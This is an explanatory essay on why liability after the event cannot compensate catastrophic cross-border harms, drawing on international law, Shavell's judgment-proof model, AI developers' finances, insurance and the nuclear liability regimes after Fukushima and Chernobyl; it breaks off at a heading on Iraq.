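# Why liability after the event cannot cover catastrophic and global harms across borders

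## What does liability for harm across borders need in order to work?

Liability is a duty to pay for harm. Suppose a factory in one country poisons a river that flows into another, or a rocket stage falls on a neighbouring country's farmland. Under international law and the private law of most countries, someone traces the harm to its source after it happens, and whoever is responsible for the source pays. This is liability after the event, or *ex post* liability. Compensation in advance, or *ex ante* compensation, is payment to people for bearing a risk, before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. The law on transboundary harm, which is harm in one state from an activity in another (the "state of origin"), consists mostly of liability after the event. Whether such liability can cover catastrophes, including those people fear from advanced artificial intelligence, depends first on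 what an ordinary claim needs to succeed.

### Three kinds of liability

Lawyers and commentators use "liability" loosely for three different things.

State responsibility is the consequence of a wrongful act, meaning conduct attributable to a state that breaches one of its international obligations. The remedy is ambitious. The state must, as far as possible, undo everything the act caused. The International Law Commission, in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), recalls an example from 1986, when pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz reached the Rhine and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence. (The Commission is a body of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law.)

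A state can be liable for harm caused by a lawful activity even if it breached no obligation. If a government launches a satellite with every precaution and the satellite falls on someone, the government still owes compensation. This is strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. States have been wary of it. The International Law Commission reviewed existing practice in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) and found that states accept strict liability "essentially" for activities in outer space.

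Civil liability falls on the company or person who runs the activity, usually through a claim in a national court. It too can be strict, and lawmakers often cap it.

One accident can raise all three. Suppose a chemical plant explodes near a border. The operator faces civil claims. Its government is responsible if it neglected its inspections, but without such neglect it is liable only under a treaty. If the inspectors did their job and the operator is bankrupt, the victims across the border have nobody to collect from unless a treaty or fund provides compensation.

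### From a smelter to a set of principles

The leading precedent is a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State. Canada and the United States signed a convention in 1935 that put the dispute before an arbitral tribunal. As Schwartz and Berlin recount in *After the Fall* (1982), the tribunal found no international decision that directly addressed the question, so it drew on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. In 1941 it held that no country may use its territory, or allow it to be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It found Canada liable for damage such as injured cropland and set up controls to keep the smelter's later emissions below a harmful level.

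Canada, not the smelting business, was held responsible for the damage, and the tribunal had authority only because both governments had agreed to give it. Later courts have still built on the principle. *Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) traces it through a line of cases at the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

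The ruling did not settle what a state owes when it has taken proper care and harm still occurs. The International Law Commission worked on that question from 1978 to 2006. Pemmaraju, its Special Rapporteur on the subject from 1997 to 2006, describes the work in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). His predecessor, Julio Barbosa, first proposed strict liability for states. Opponents objected that the activities in question were lawful. Developing countries, with the Bhopal gas disaster in India in mind, worried that a host state might have to answer for a plant that a foreign multinational controlled and whose risks the state could not assess. By 1996 Barbosa was instead proposing that the state be liable for failures of due diligence and the operator be liable without fault. Meanwhile, the Commission had split the subject in two and decided to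 finish prevention before compensation.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention require the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. They cover activities with a low probability of disaster as well as those with a high probability of lesser damage. But the duty is one of conduct. The Commission wrote that due diligence does not guarantee that no harm will occur, so a state that regulated carefully has not breached the duty, however large the damage.

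The 2006 principles place primary liability on the operator. The Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), an unofficial copy of the text, defines the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. The victim need not prove fault, though the operator's liability may be limited. If the operator's money runs out, industry or state funds should supplement it, but the Commission did not fix the state's share. An earlier draft in the United Nations records states the modest principle behind these rules, that the victim should not have to bear the entire loss.

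Victims should receive "prompt and adequate compensation", a phrase that also appears in the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006). *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a chapter on liability for environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction, follows the International Law Commission's commentary in interpreting "adequate". Under that interpretation, compensation can be less than full if it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage, so treaty caps on recovery can be acceptable. "Prompt" requires procedures that victims can access and that do not take years. The chapter adds that an award is not adequate if the responsible party cannot or will not pay it, which matters a good deal for catastrophes.

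The Commission made the principles a non-binding declaration, partly because it thought they would win wider acceptance than an attempt to harmonise national laws. It declined to say which parts were already customary law. Victims cannot sue on the principles, though a government can use them as a model for a treaty or statute.

### Cosmos 954

For space objects, by contrast, states did bind themselves to liability. Under Article II of the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth. The drafters wanted victims to receive "a full and equitable measure of compensation", according to the preamble in McGill University's *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object*. This is a higher standard than the adequate compensation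 called for in 2006.

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, tested liability across borders when it broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, contains the full text of Canada's Statement of Claim. According to the claim, debris fell on parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials to expect no sizeable hazard, only insignificant local pollution. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board then searched until October, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so.

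The search and clean-up cost Canada just under C$14 million, but it claimed only C$6,041,174.70, mostly because it excluded what it would have spent on personnel and equipment anyway. It also claimed no interest and left out the American help, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars.

Canada and the Soviet Union met three times in 1980 and signed a protocol on 2 April 1981, in which the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Cohen (1981), in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash*, put the payment at $2.55 million, evidently in US dollars, and noted that it was less than half the original claim. The payment was also a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

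*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, attributes the sum Canada received partly to earlier lump-sum settlements, the question of how long to go on negotiating, and politics. It therefore calls it "an oversimplification" to infer that even the best liability treaty pays only half of a claim. That seems right, but these factors shape a bargain between governments, and a victim who depends on such a bargain lacks an enforceable right to full payment. The terms of the settlement support this. The protocol contained no express admission of liability. Canada had reserved the right to claim later for damage it had not yet identified, but the text reproduced by UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, in *Protocol between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Union* (1981) settles "all matters connected with"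 the satellite's disintegration. Canada would therefore have had to bear the loss from any contamination found afterwards.

### What every claim needs

This disaster was a comparatively easy case because nobody had to argue about who owned the satellite or whether the crash had scattered the debris. It is therefore useful for identifying the conditions that a working claim depends on.

Liability works only if a claimant survives the harm. Canada's army, nuclear regulator and treasury were intact after the re-entry, and its officials could account for their spending to the cent. Its ally, the United States, also offered technical help within minutes.

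Liability requires an identifiable payer with enough assets. In the Cosmos 954 case, the Soviet Union was identifiable because it had notified the UN of the launch, one fragment bore Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet academician confirmed the debris's origin before a UN subcommittee. It could also easily afford the C$3 million it paid.

The claimant also needs a forum with jurisdiction, and the arrangements for this were weaker. Both states were parties to the Convention, which gave them common rules and a Claims Commission if talks failed. But under Article XIX, as reproduced by IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, the Commission's decision binds the parties only if they have agreed that it should. Otherwise the Commission issues a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith". Austria has declared that it will treat such decisions as binding, but only towards states that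 accept the same obligation, according to the UK Government's copy of the treaty.

Finally, liability needs enforcement. A private creditor with a judgment can usually ask a court to seize the debtor's property. Canada had no such remedy against the Soviet Union. It was paid because the Soviet Union preferred to settle, since the bill was modest, it had signed a treaty, and it would go on dealing with Canada as a neighbour across the Arctic.

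### Cross-border AI harm under present law

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes states liable for damage caused by satellites they launch, but no comparable treaty covers AI. Someone harmed by an AI system built or run abroad has to base a claim on national laws and treaties written for other purposes.

It is unclear whether the International Law Commission's two texts cover harm from AI. They apply to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences", a test the Commission added to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. In the commentary's example, a weapons stockpile falls within the articles because it might blow up by accident, a danger that lies in the weapons' physical properties. The chance that someone will one day fire the weapons is not enough. A model that a stranger uses to design a pathogen resembles the weapon that someone else fires.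 A system that malfunctions and opens the valves of a foreign chemical plant is more like the accidental explosion, but the Commission also wanted the activity itself to have "a physical quality", and it is debatable whether running software has one.

Walton takes a broader view of the underlying duty and would apply liability for transboundary harm to state-sponsored cyber attacks too small to count as a use of force. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea without naming any rule of international law that North Korea had broken. Her proposal concerns what states do to each other. Extending it to an accident at a private AI developer would be a further step, and under the existing rules the developer's government would be responsible only if the claimant could show a failure of due diligence.

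That leaves civil claims against companies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that debates on AI liability remain mostly national even though AI systems operate across borders. Even a small dispute can raise the questions of which country's courts and which country's law would govern. This happened when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, though the claim never went ahead. Tran also imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the local firm is a fairly clear defendant, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

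The European Union has gone furthest in updating its rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts may presume some of what must be proved when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the claimant can seek compensation from an importer or another representative within it. This last rule is the most valuable for cross-border harm because it gives the claimant a local defendant and a local court. But the directive covers only the Union's own market, and it compensates only individual people, so a state in Canada's position could not use it to recover the cost of a clean-up. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would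 have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but it never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The argument that liability runs out

States could, in principle, close these gaps by signing an AI liability convention modeled on the space treaty, dropping the physical-consequences test and agreeing to binding decisions. The argument against relying on liability is that it would still fail in three cases even if states did all of this.

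Liability for harm across borders can fail in three ways. First, the damage may exceed everything the payer owns, so the claimant wins but collects only a fraction of what is owed. Second, the damage may destroy the courts and states that would have to bring, hear and enforce the claim. Third, the harm may be global, falling on all or nearly all states at once, including the state where it originated. There is then no longer an injured party on one side of a border and a solvent wrongdoer on the other. One event could cause all three failures.

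Liability deters harm as well as compensating for it. An operator takes precautions when they cost less than the damages it expects to pay. If it knows it will pay nothing more once a disaster passes a certain size, the risk of harm beyond that size gives it no financial reason to be careful.

The argument's conclusion from these failures is that if people exposed to the risk of a catastrophe cannot count on payment afterwards, any compensation must reach them another way, through a charge on the risk, a fund that the risk's creators fill in advance, or a share of the benefits. This step needs its own defence. Even if liability fails in all three cases, the alternatives could fail too, or the people exposed could be entitled to have nobody run the risk at all.

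## What happens when the damage is larger than everything the company owns?

Lawyers and economists call someone "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay everything they are liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care they take before any accident.

### Shavell's model

The model has a potential injurer, who can take care, and victims, who can do nothing to protect themselves. It uses four quantities:

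- *x* is the cost of the care the injurer takes.
- *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. It falls as care rises, but each extra dollar of care lowers it by less than the one before.
- *L* is the loss if an accident happens.
- *y* is the injurer's assets, which are smaller than *L*.

Society bears both the cost of care, *x*, and the expected harm, *p*(*x*)*L*, so the efficient level of care minimizes their sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care lowers expected harm by one dollar.

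Suppose that liability is strict and that the injurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the average outcome. An accident costs the injurer the smaller of the damage, *L*, and its assets, *y*, because it cannot pay more than it owns. When the damage exceeds its assets, the injurer therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, where *x* is its spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) uses this expression in its basic version of the model.

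The two sums differ only in that *y* has replaced *L*. Since *y* is smaller, the last dollar of efficient care saves the injurer less than a dollar, so the injurer stops spending sooner. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. A richer injurer takes more care because more of its own money is at stake, but it still takes too little until its assets match the loss. In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care.

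The same gap affects whether a company takes up a risky activity at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100m in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if the benefits don't justify the danger, because it weighs them only against what it expects to pay in damages, and it can't pay more than it owns.

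### One precaution, two liability rules

Suppose an AI company is worth $1tn and has a 0.1% chance this year of causing a $5tn loss. A $2bn precaution would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $5bn to $2.5bn, so it would save society more than it costs. But the company can lose at most $1tn, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss only from $1bn to $0.5bn. It would have to spend $2bn to save $0.5bn, so it declines. Under strict liability, the company would have to be worth $4tn before the precaution paid for itself.

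The company would have even less reason to pay for a precaution that made the disaster smaller. If it spent the $2bn on a shutdown procedure that held the damage to $2tn, it would save nothing, because the smaller loss would still bankrupt it.

Shavell finds that negligence does better than strict liability here. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require the efficient level of care, taking it saves the injurer more than it would under strict liability, because it removes the liability altogether instead of making a payout less likely. In the example, spending the $2bn would now save the company its whole expected loss of $1bn, instead of half. The company still declines, but it would accept if it were worth $2tn. In Shavell's model, too, injurers start taking efficient care while their assets are still smaller than the loss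 they could cause.

This advantage has drawbacks. A company that took due care owes nothing, so victims of an accident that happens anyway go uncompensated, however rich the company is. The company also has no financial reason to ask whether the activity is worth the remaining risk. And a court has to know what due care is, which seems much harder for training a new AI model than for driving a car.

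Shavell assumes that care takes effort and doesn't use up money that could pay damages, but safety work at an AI company is expensive. Miceli and Segerson, following a 1990 paper by Beard, point out that if an accident bankrupts the company, the victims take whatever it has left, so money already spent on care comes out of their share. A dollar of care therefore costs the owners slightly less than a dollar on average, which can even lead a company to take too much care. For rare catastrophes, though, this discount is negligible. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, a dollar of care costs the owners 99.9 cents. Miceli and Segerson's equations imply that the company would then overspend on care only if its remaining assets came to more than 99.9% of the damage, so a company that could pay only a fifth of the damage would not overspend.

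### A running example with three accidents

In Shavell's model the loss has a single size, but an AI developer could cause accidents of very different sizes. The invented example below has three. The last column shows the average cost of each to a company with $1tn to lose.

| Loss | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1% | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
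| $5tn | 0.1% | $5bn | $1bn |
| $100tn | 0.02% | $20bn | $0.2bn |
| Total | | $25.1bn | $1.3bn |

For scale, world GDP last year was $118tn, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

The company can expect to pay for about 5% of the expected harm it creates. The $100tn accident accounts for four-fifths of that expected harm but adds less to the company's expected bill than the $5tn accident, because either would bankrupt the company and the larger one is less likely.

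The 5% figure depends heavily on the probabilities assumed for each accident. The company would pay all of a $10bn loss, a fifth of a $5tn loss and a hundredth of a $100tn loss. Its overall share is the average of those fractions, weighted by how much each accident contributes to expected harm. Without the $100tn accident, the share rises to about 22%. If both of the larger accidents are a hundred times less likely than assumed, the company faces about a third of the expected harm. If they are a thousand times less likely, it faces about 80%, and ordinary liability mostly works.

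People may disagree about whether liability is enough for AI because they disagree about how likely the largest losses are, which is an input to the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce liability for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products, but put too little pressure on companies to prevent other kinds of catastrophe.

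### What today's developers could pay

A company worth $1tn is now a realistic assumption. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, it was worth about $1.5tn, counting employee stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, which put the company at about $2tn, but closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The closing price implies a value of about $1.75tn on the same count of shares.

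A company's valuation can vary widely depending on which shares are counted. Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise* shows that a price of $78 a share valued the company at $1.4tn with options and similar claims included, but at about $1tn based on outstanding shares alone.

The figures for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still private, are less certain. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that investors valued the company at $1.25tn in early November. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from OpenAI. The last valuation OpenAI announced was $852bn, in March.

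Even these high valuations don't change the result much. If the company in the running example had $2tn to lose, it would face 10% of the expected harm instead of 5%.

Market value is a reasonable figure for *y* as a measure of how much the owners stand to lose, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. It depends on the profits investors expect, and a company that had just caused a $5tn disaster might not make any. A bankruptcy court could give the victims shares in the company, but that would help them only if customers and governments still wanted it to operate.

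Cash is a more cautious measure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's cash at $131bn in October. The share offering was then due to raise about $79.4bn and a private placement another $26bn, bringing the total to roughly $236bn, not counting any spending since. That would pay for less than 5% of a $5tn loss and about a quarter of 1% of a $100tn loss.

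Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7bn is due in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would presumably claim for broken contracts.

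Could the companies pay out of future income instead? Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17bn. At that rate, a $5tn loss equals more than seventy years of its sales, before it has paid for a single chip. It also made an operating loss of $567m in the quarter, as Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, noted. (Its far larger net loss of $104bn over nine months was mostly a non-cash accounting charge.)

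OpenAI had revenue of $10bn and an operating loss of $10.9bn, according to investor documents that the *Wall Street Journal* viewed. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so their sales aren't directly comparable. Reports from unnamed sources also differ on OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September, with one putting it at $50bn and another at $70bn.

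In the model, companies care only about money, but real ones may have other motives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Mowshowitz's less generous reading of the prospectus is that Anthropic won't slow the pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. A developer might well take the $2bn precaution out of conscience, or because its staff don't want to die. But liability would have little to do with that choice, and if the precaution failed, the victims would still go mostly uncompensated.

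### Keeping assets out of reach

So far we have treated *y* as fixed, but a company can also choose it. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s, when accidents rose sharply and many victims who won in court couldn't collect. A jury awarded $3.2m to one man left permanently disabled, but he settled for $132,000. Most cabs carried minimal insurance, and their most valuable asset was the medallion, the licence to operate, worth about $275,000. Owners of large fleets often split them into many small companies with two or three medallions each, so an accident put only one small company's assets at risk.

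An AI developer could in principle do the same with a thinly funded subsidiary. Suppose the company in the running example moves its riskiest work into a subsidiary with $10bn, and courts respect the separation. The subsidiary faces an expected cost of $0.112bn a year, less than half of 1% of the expected harm, even though the group is as rich as before. However, courts do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay.

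Borrowing can have a similar effect. Taxi owners used their medallions as security for loans, and a secured lender collects before accident victims do. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion worth $300, earns $200 with it and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of damage. After an accident, the victims can collect $500 if they are paid before the lender, but only $200 if they are paid after. The entrepreneur prefers to have the lender paid first because that leaves the entrepreneur $30 better off on average, all of it at the victims' expense.

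This could matter for AI because data centres and chips are expensive assets that lenders may want as security. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to use debt "at some point in the future", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). He was describing ordinary corporate finance, not a plan to avoid liability, but if the borrowing were secured, lenders would still be paid before victims.

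Researchers disagree about how often companies deliberately shed risk in this way. Che and Spier cite work by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that the number of small American corporations rose by 20% between 1967 and 1980 and attributed this to large firms handing risky operations to small ones. Brooks, however, found that oil companies brought more of the work in-house when liability for oil spills increased, perhaps because they needed tighter control over safety. A large AI developer might have the same reason to keep dangerous work in-house.

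### Why insurance leaves most of the gap

Injurers who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to buy insurance that could pay for it. If the person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for $70,000 of liability that he would never have had to bear. A $30,000 policy wouldn't help him, because the victim would collect that and then take his own $30,000 as well. Insurance starts to protect his money only once it pays more than the $70,000 he could never have paid himself.

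Shavell shows that, even at a fair price, a risk-averse injurer will buy no cover if its assets are below a certain level. A risk-neutral injurer will buy none if its assets are smaller than the loss. Trout notes that firms are typically risk-neutral. They buy insurance for other reasons, such as an insurer's skill in handling claims, but those reasons don't justify trillions of dollars of cover. If a company with $1tn in assets bought a $5tn policy, four-fifths of the premium would pay for cover that protects only the victims. For a $100tn policy, the share would be 99%.

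A law could make the company buy the policy anyway, but an insurer would have to be able to cover the loss, and insurers have limited assets too. The fair premium for a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5tn loss is $5bn a year. An insurer that saved all of it would need a thousand years to collect $5tn, and the accident could happen in the first year.

Insurers usually handle losses too large for one company by pooling many separate risks. In car insurance, for example, premiums from drivers who don't crash pay for those who do. Pooling works badly for AI because there are only a few leading developers, and one catastrophe could bring claims on life, property and business policies at once. A $100tn loss would be about 85% of a year's world output, which no private pool could plausibly pay.

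Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, according to Trout. A developer with an ordinary liability policy could therefore have no cover for the two larger accidents in the running example, which make up more than 99% of the expected harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, still thinks insurers could make developers more careful. He proposes a specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He doesn't expect one to form unless governments step in. A mutual would rely on the other developers' money to cover one developer's loss, but an AI catastrophe could wreck the value of the whole industry at once.

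Victims could also insure themselves, as drivers do against uninsured motorists. Shavell points out that this would in principle solve the compensation problem if victims understood the risk and bought enough cover. That might work for a $10bn accident, but after a $5tn accident the victims' insurers would be unable to pay too, and the victims would have been paying premiums for a danger that someone else created.

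If the company cannot pay for all the damage, a government may step in after the disaster. Hoping for this can make developers less careful, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard", because a company that expects a bailout expects to lose even less than its own assets.

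## Can states pay what companies cannot?

Governments can pay for disasters that would bankrupt any company, because they can tax, borrow for decades and often print money. Lawmakers have relied on this since the 1950s, when they began committing public money to cover accidents at private nuclear reactors.

### How nuclear law shares the bill

Under the international nuclear conventions, only the company that operates a reactor is liable for an accident, and its liability is strict. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims claim from the operator and can't sue the valve's manufacturer. This rule, called channelling, means victims don't have to work out which of many suppliers was at fault. As Tran explains, their claims also all go to the country where the accident happened. The operator usually has a cap on its liability and must carry insurance up to that cap. Public money may then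 add to that amount.

When states were drafting the Paris Convention of 1960, Germany and Austria objected that channelling put efficiency ahead of justice, since a negligent supplier could escape liability altogether.

The Paris Convention covers 16 countries, mostly in Western Europe, with nearly a quarter of the world's operating reactors. Since January 2022 it has made operators liable for at least €700m, up from about €6m, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. Thirteen of the 16 countries also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Its amending treaty, the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party*, raises the total to €1.5bn per accident. After the operator's €700m, the state where the reactor stands provides up to €500m, and the members together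 provide the last €300m.

The Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. It originally set a minimum of $5m, measured at the 1963 price of gold. A 1997 revision, which only some members have joined, raised this to 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $420m at December 2021 exchange rates.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also from 1997, asks each member to make 300 million Special Drawing Rights available at home and tops this up with contributions from all members. For an accident in the United States, the top-up would currently be no more than about $57m, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

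The United States guarantees by far the largest sum for nuclear accidents, but most of it comes from the nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158m per reactor, whichever site had the accident. A 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Contributions are capped at $24.7m per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

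If damages exceeded $16.3bn, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary litigation might not. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst American nuclear accident so far, barely tested the arrangement. Insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of cover.

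### Who paid for Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese law made TEPCO alone liable, with no cap, but required only ¥120bn of insurance or similar cover for the site. TEPCO has since paid nearly a hundred times that sum in compensation.

Japan's government now estimates the full cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4tn ($156bn at 150 yen to the dollar), including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors, according to The Japan News' *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). In 2016 the government nearly doubled its estimate, from ¥11tn to ¥21.5tn, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The estimate could rise again, because the full-scale removal of melted fuel hasn't started.

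TEPCO expects compensation alone to reach ¥13.8tn, or about $92bn at the same exchange rate. The table compares this with the sums in the nuclear regimes.

| Regime | Sum available | Share of $92bn |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, revised minimum | $0.42bn | 0.5% |
| Paris and Brussels Conventions, revised | $1.7bn | 2% |
| Price-Anderson Act, one reactor | $16.3bn | 18% |
| Price-Anderson Act, three reactors at one site | $47.8bn | 52% |

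The treaty figures are minimums, and some countries require more from their operators. But after a European accident on the scale of Fukushima, victims would depend almost entirely on money that no convention obliges anyone to pay.

TEPCO is supposed to bear about ¥17tn of the ¥23.4tn total, but the state has been advancing the money for compensation. The following figures come from 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), a news article on a report that Japan's Board of Audit issued on 5 November 2026. By the end of fiscal 2025, TEPCO had paid ¥11.68tn. About two-thirds went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest paid for decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. The state had supplied TEPCO with ¥11.5tn for these payments, 98% of what TEPCO had paid.

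The government gives special bonds, up to ¥15.4tn, to a public corporation that supports TEPCO. When TEPCO needs money for compensation, the corporation cashes in some of the bonds and passes on the proceeds. The government raises the cash by borrowing from banks for a year at a time. The corporation pays the government back with levies on nuclear operators, public money earmarked for soil storage and, eventually, the sale of its TEPCO shares.

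Companies that had nothing to do with the accident are therefore helping to pay for it. TEPCO pays ¥67.5bn of a general levy of ¥194.6bn a year, and Japan's other nuclear operators pay the remaining ¥127.1bn. TEPCO also pays an extra levy that varies with its financial results. It paid nothing extra for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices caused it to make a loss, then ¥230bn for 2023 and ¥40bn for 2025.

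If the plan works, the government will get its money back by fiscal 2050, with TEPCO's own levies providing about a third of the ¥15.4tn. The plan assumes the corporation can sell its TEPCO shares at ¥1,500 each, but they averaged ¥615 in fiscal 2025. If the share price and the extra levy stay at their 2025 levels, repayment will last until 2065, more than half a century after the accident. Taxpayers also pay the interest on the government's loans, which these estimates leave out. At the average rate in March 2026, that interest would be about ¥102bn a year.

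No court ordered the government to provide this money. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable for the accident, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the court dismissed appeals in nine more class actions, leaving in place rulings that TEPCO was liable and the state was not. TEPCO's shareholders won a judgment in 2022 ordering four former executives to pay ¥13tn, far more than they could have paid, but the Tokyo High Court overturned it in 2025.

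Japan's government paid for damage far beyond a company's means, and most of the victims got some compensation, which supports the view that governments can pay what companies cannot. But Japan is rich, the total bill is only about 4% of its annual economic output, and the government was mainly helping its own citizens, who vote. It would be harder to get a government to pay for a disaster whose victims live abroad.

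### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material from Soviet Ukraine across much of Europe. Farmers in several countries had to destroy crops or keep livestock off the market, and some British sheep farms remained under restrictions until 2012. West Germany, Britain, Sweden and others spent public money on monitoring and on compensating their own farmers. Some of these governments reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but none brought a formal claim.

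Lawyers have offered several explanations. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so no treaty made it or its reactor operator liable to foreigners. Even the Vienna Convention let states cap an operator's liability at as little as $5m, a minimum set in 1963. A claimant would have had to rely on the general duty not to harm other states, and it was unclear whether a state had to pay under that duty without proof that it had been careless. The Soviet Union hadn't accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so there was no obvious court to decide the question. It also argued that other countries' restrictions on food had been excessive.

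Proving the damage would also have been difficult. A government could add up the cost of its destroyed milk and vegetables, but it could hardly show which of its citizens' later cancers came from Chernobyl. Many possible claimants also had reactors of their own, and winning a strict liability claim would have helped create a rule that their neighbours could later use against them. Some governments also thought that getting Soviet cooperation on safety was more useful than arguing about money.

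After Chernobyl, governments changed the rules for future accidents. Within months they had agreed treaties on early notification and emergency assistance. In 1988 a Joint Protocol linked the Paris and Vienna Conventions, so that victims in one group of countries could claim for an accident in the other. Many of today's liability amounts also date from after 1986, according to the timeline in the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, a nuclear transport association. But the Soviet Union paid nothing to Chernobyl's victims in other countries, who received compensation only from their own governments, if at all.

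A treaty on AI liability would face the same obstacle, because the states whose developers create most of the risk would also be the most likely defendants. Nuclear states had the same reason for caution in 1986.

### How Iraq paid

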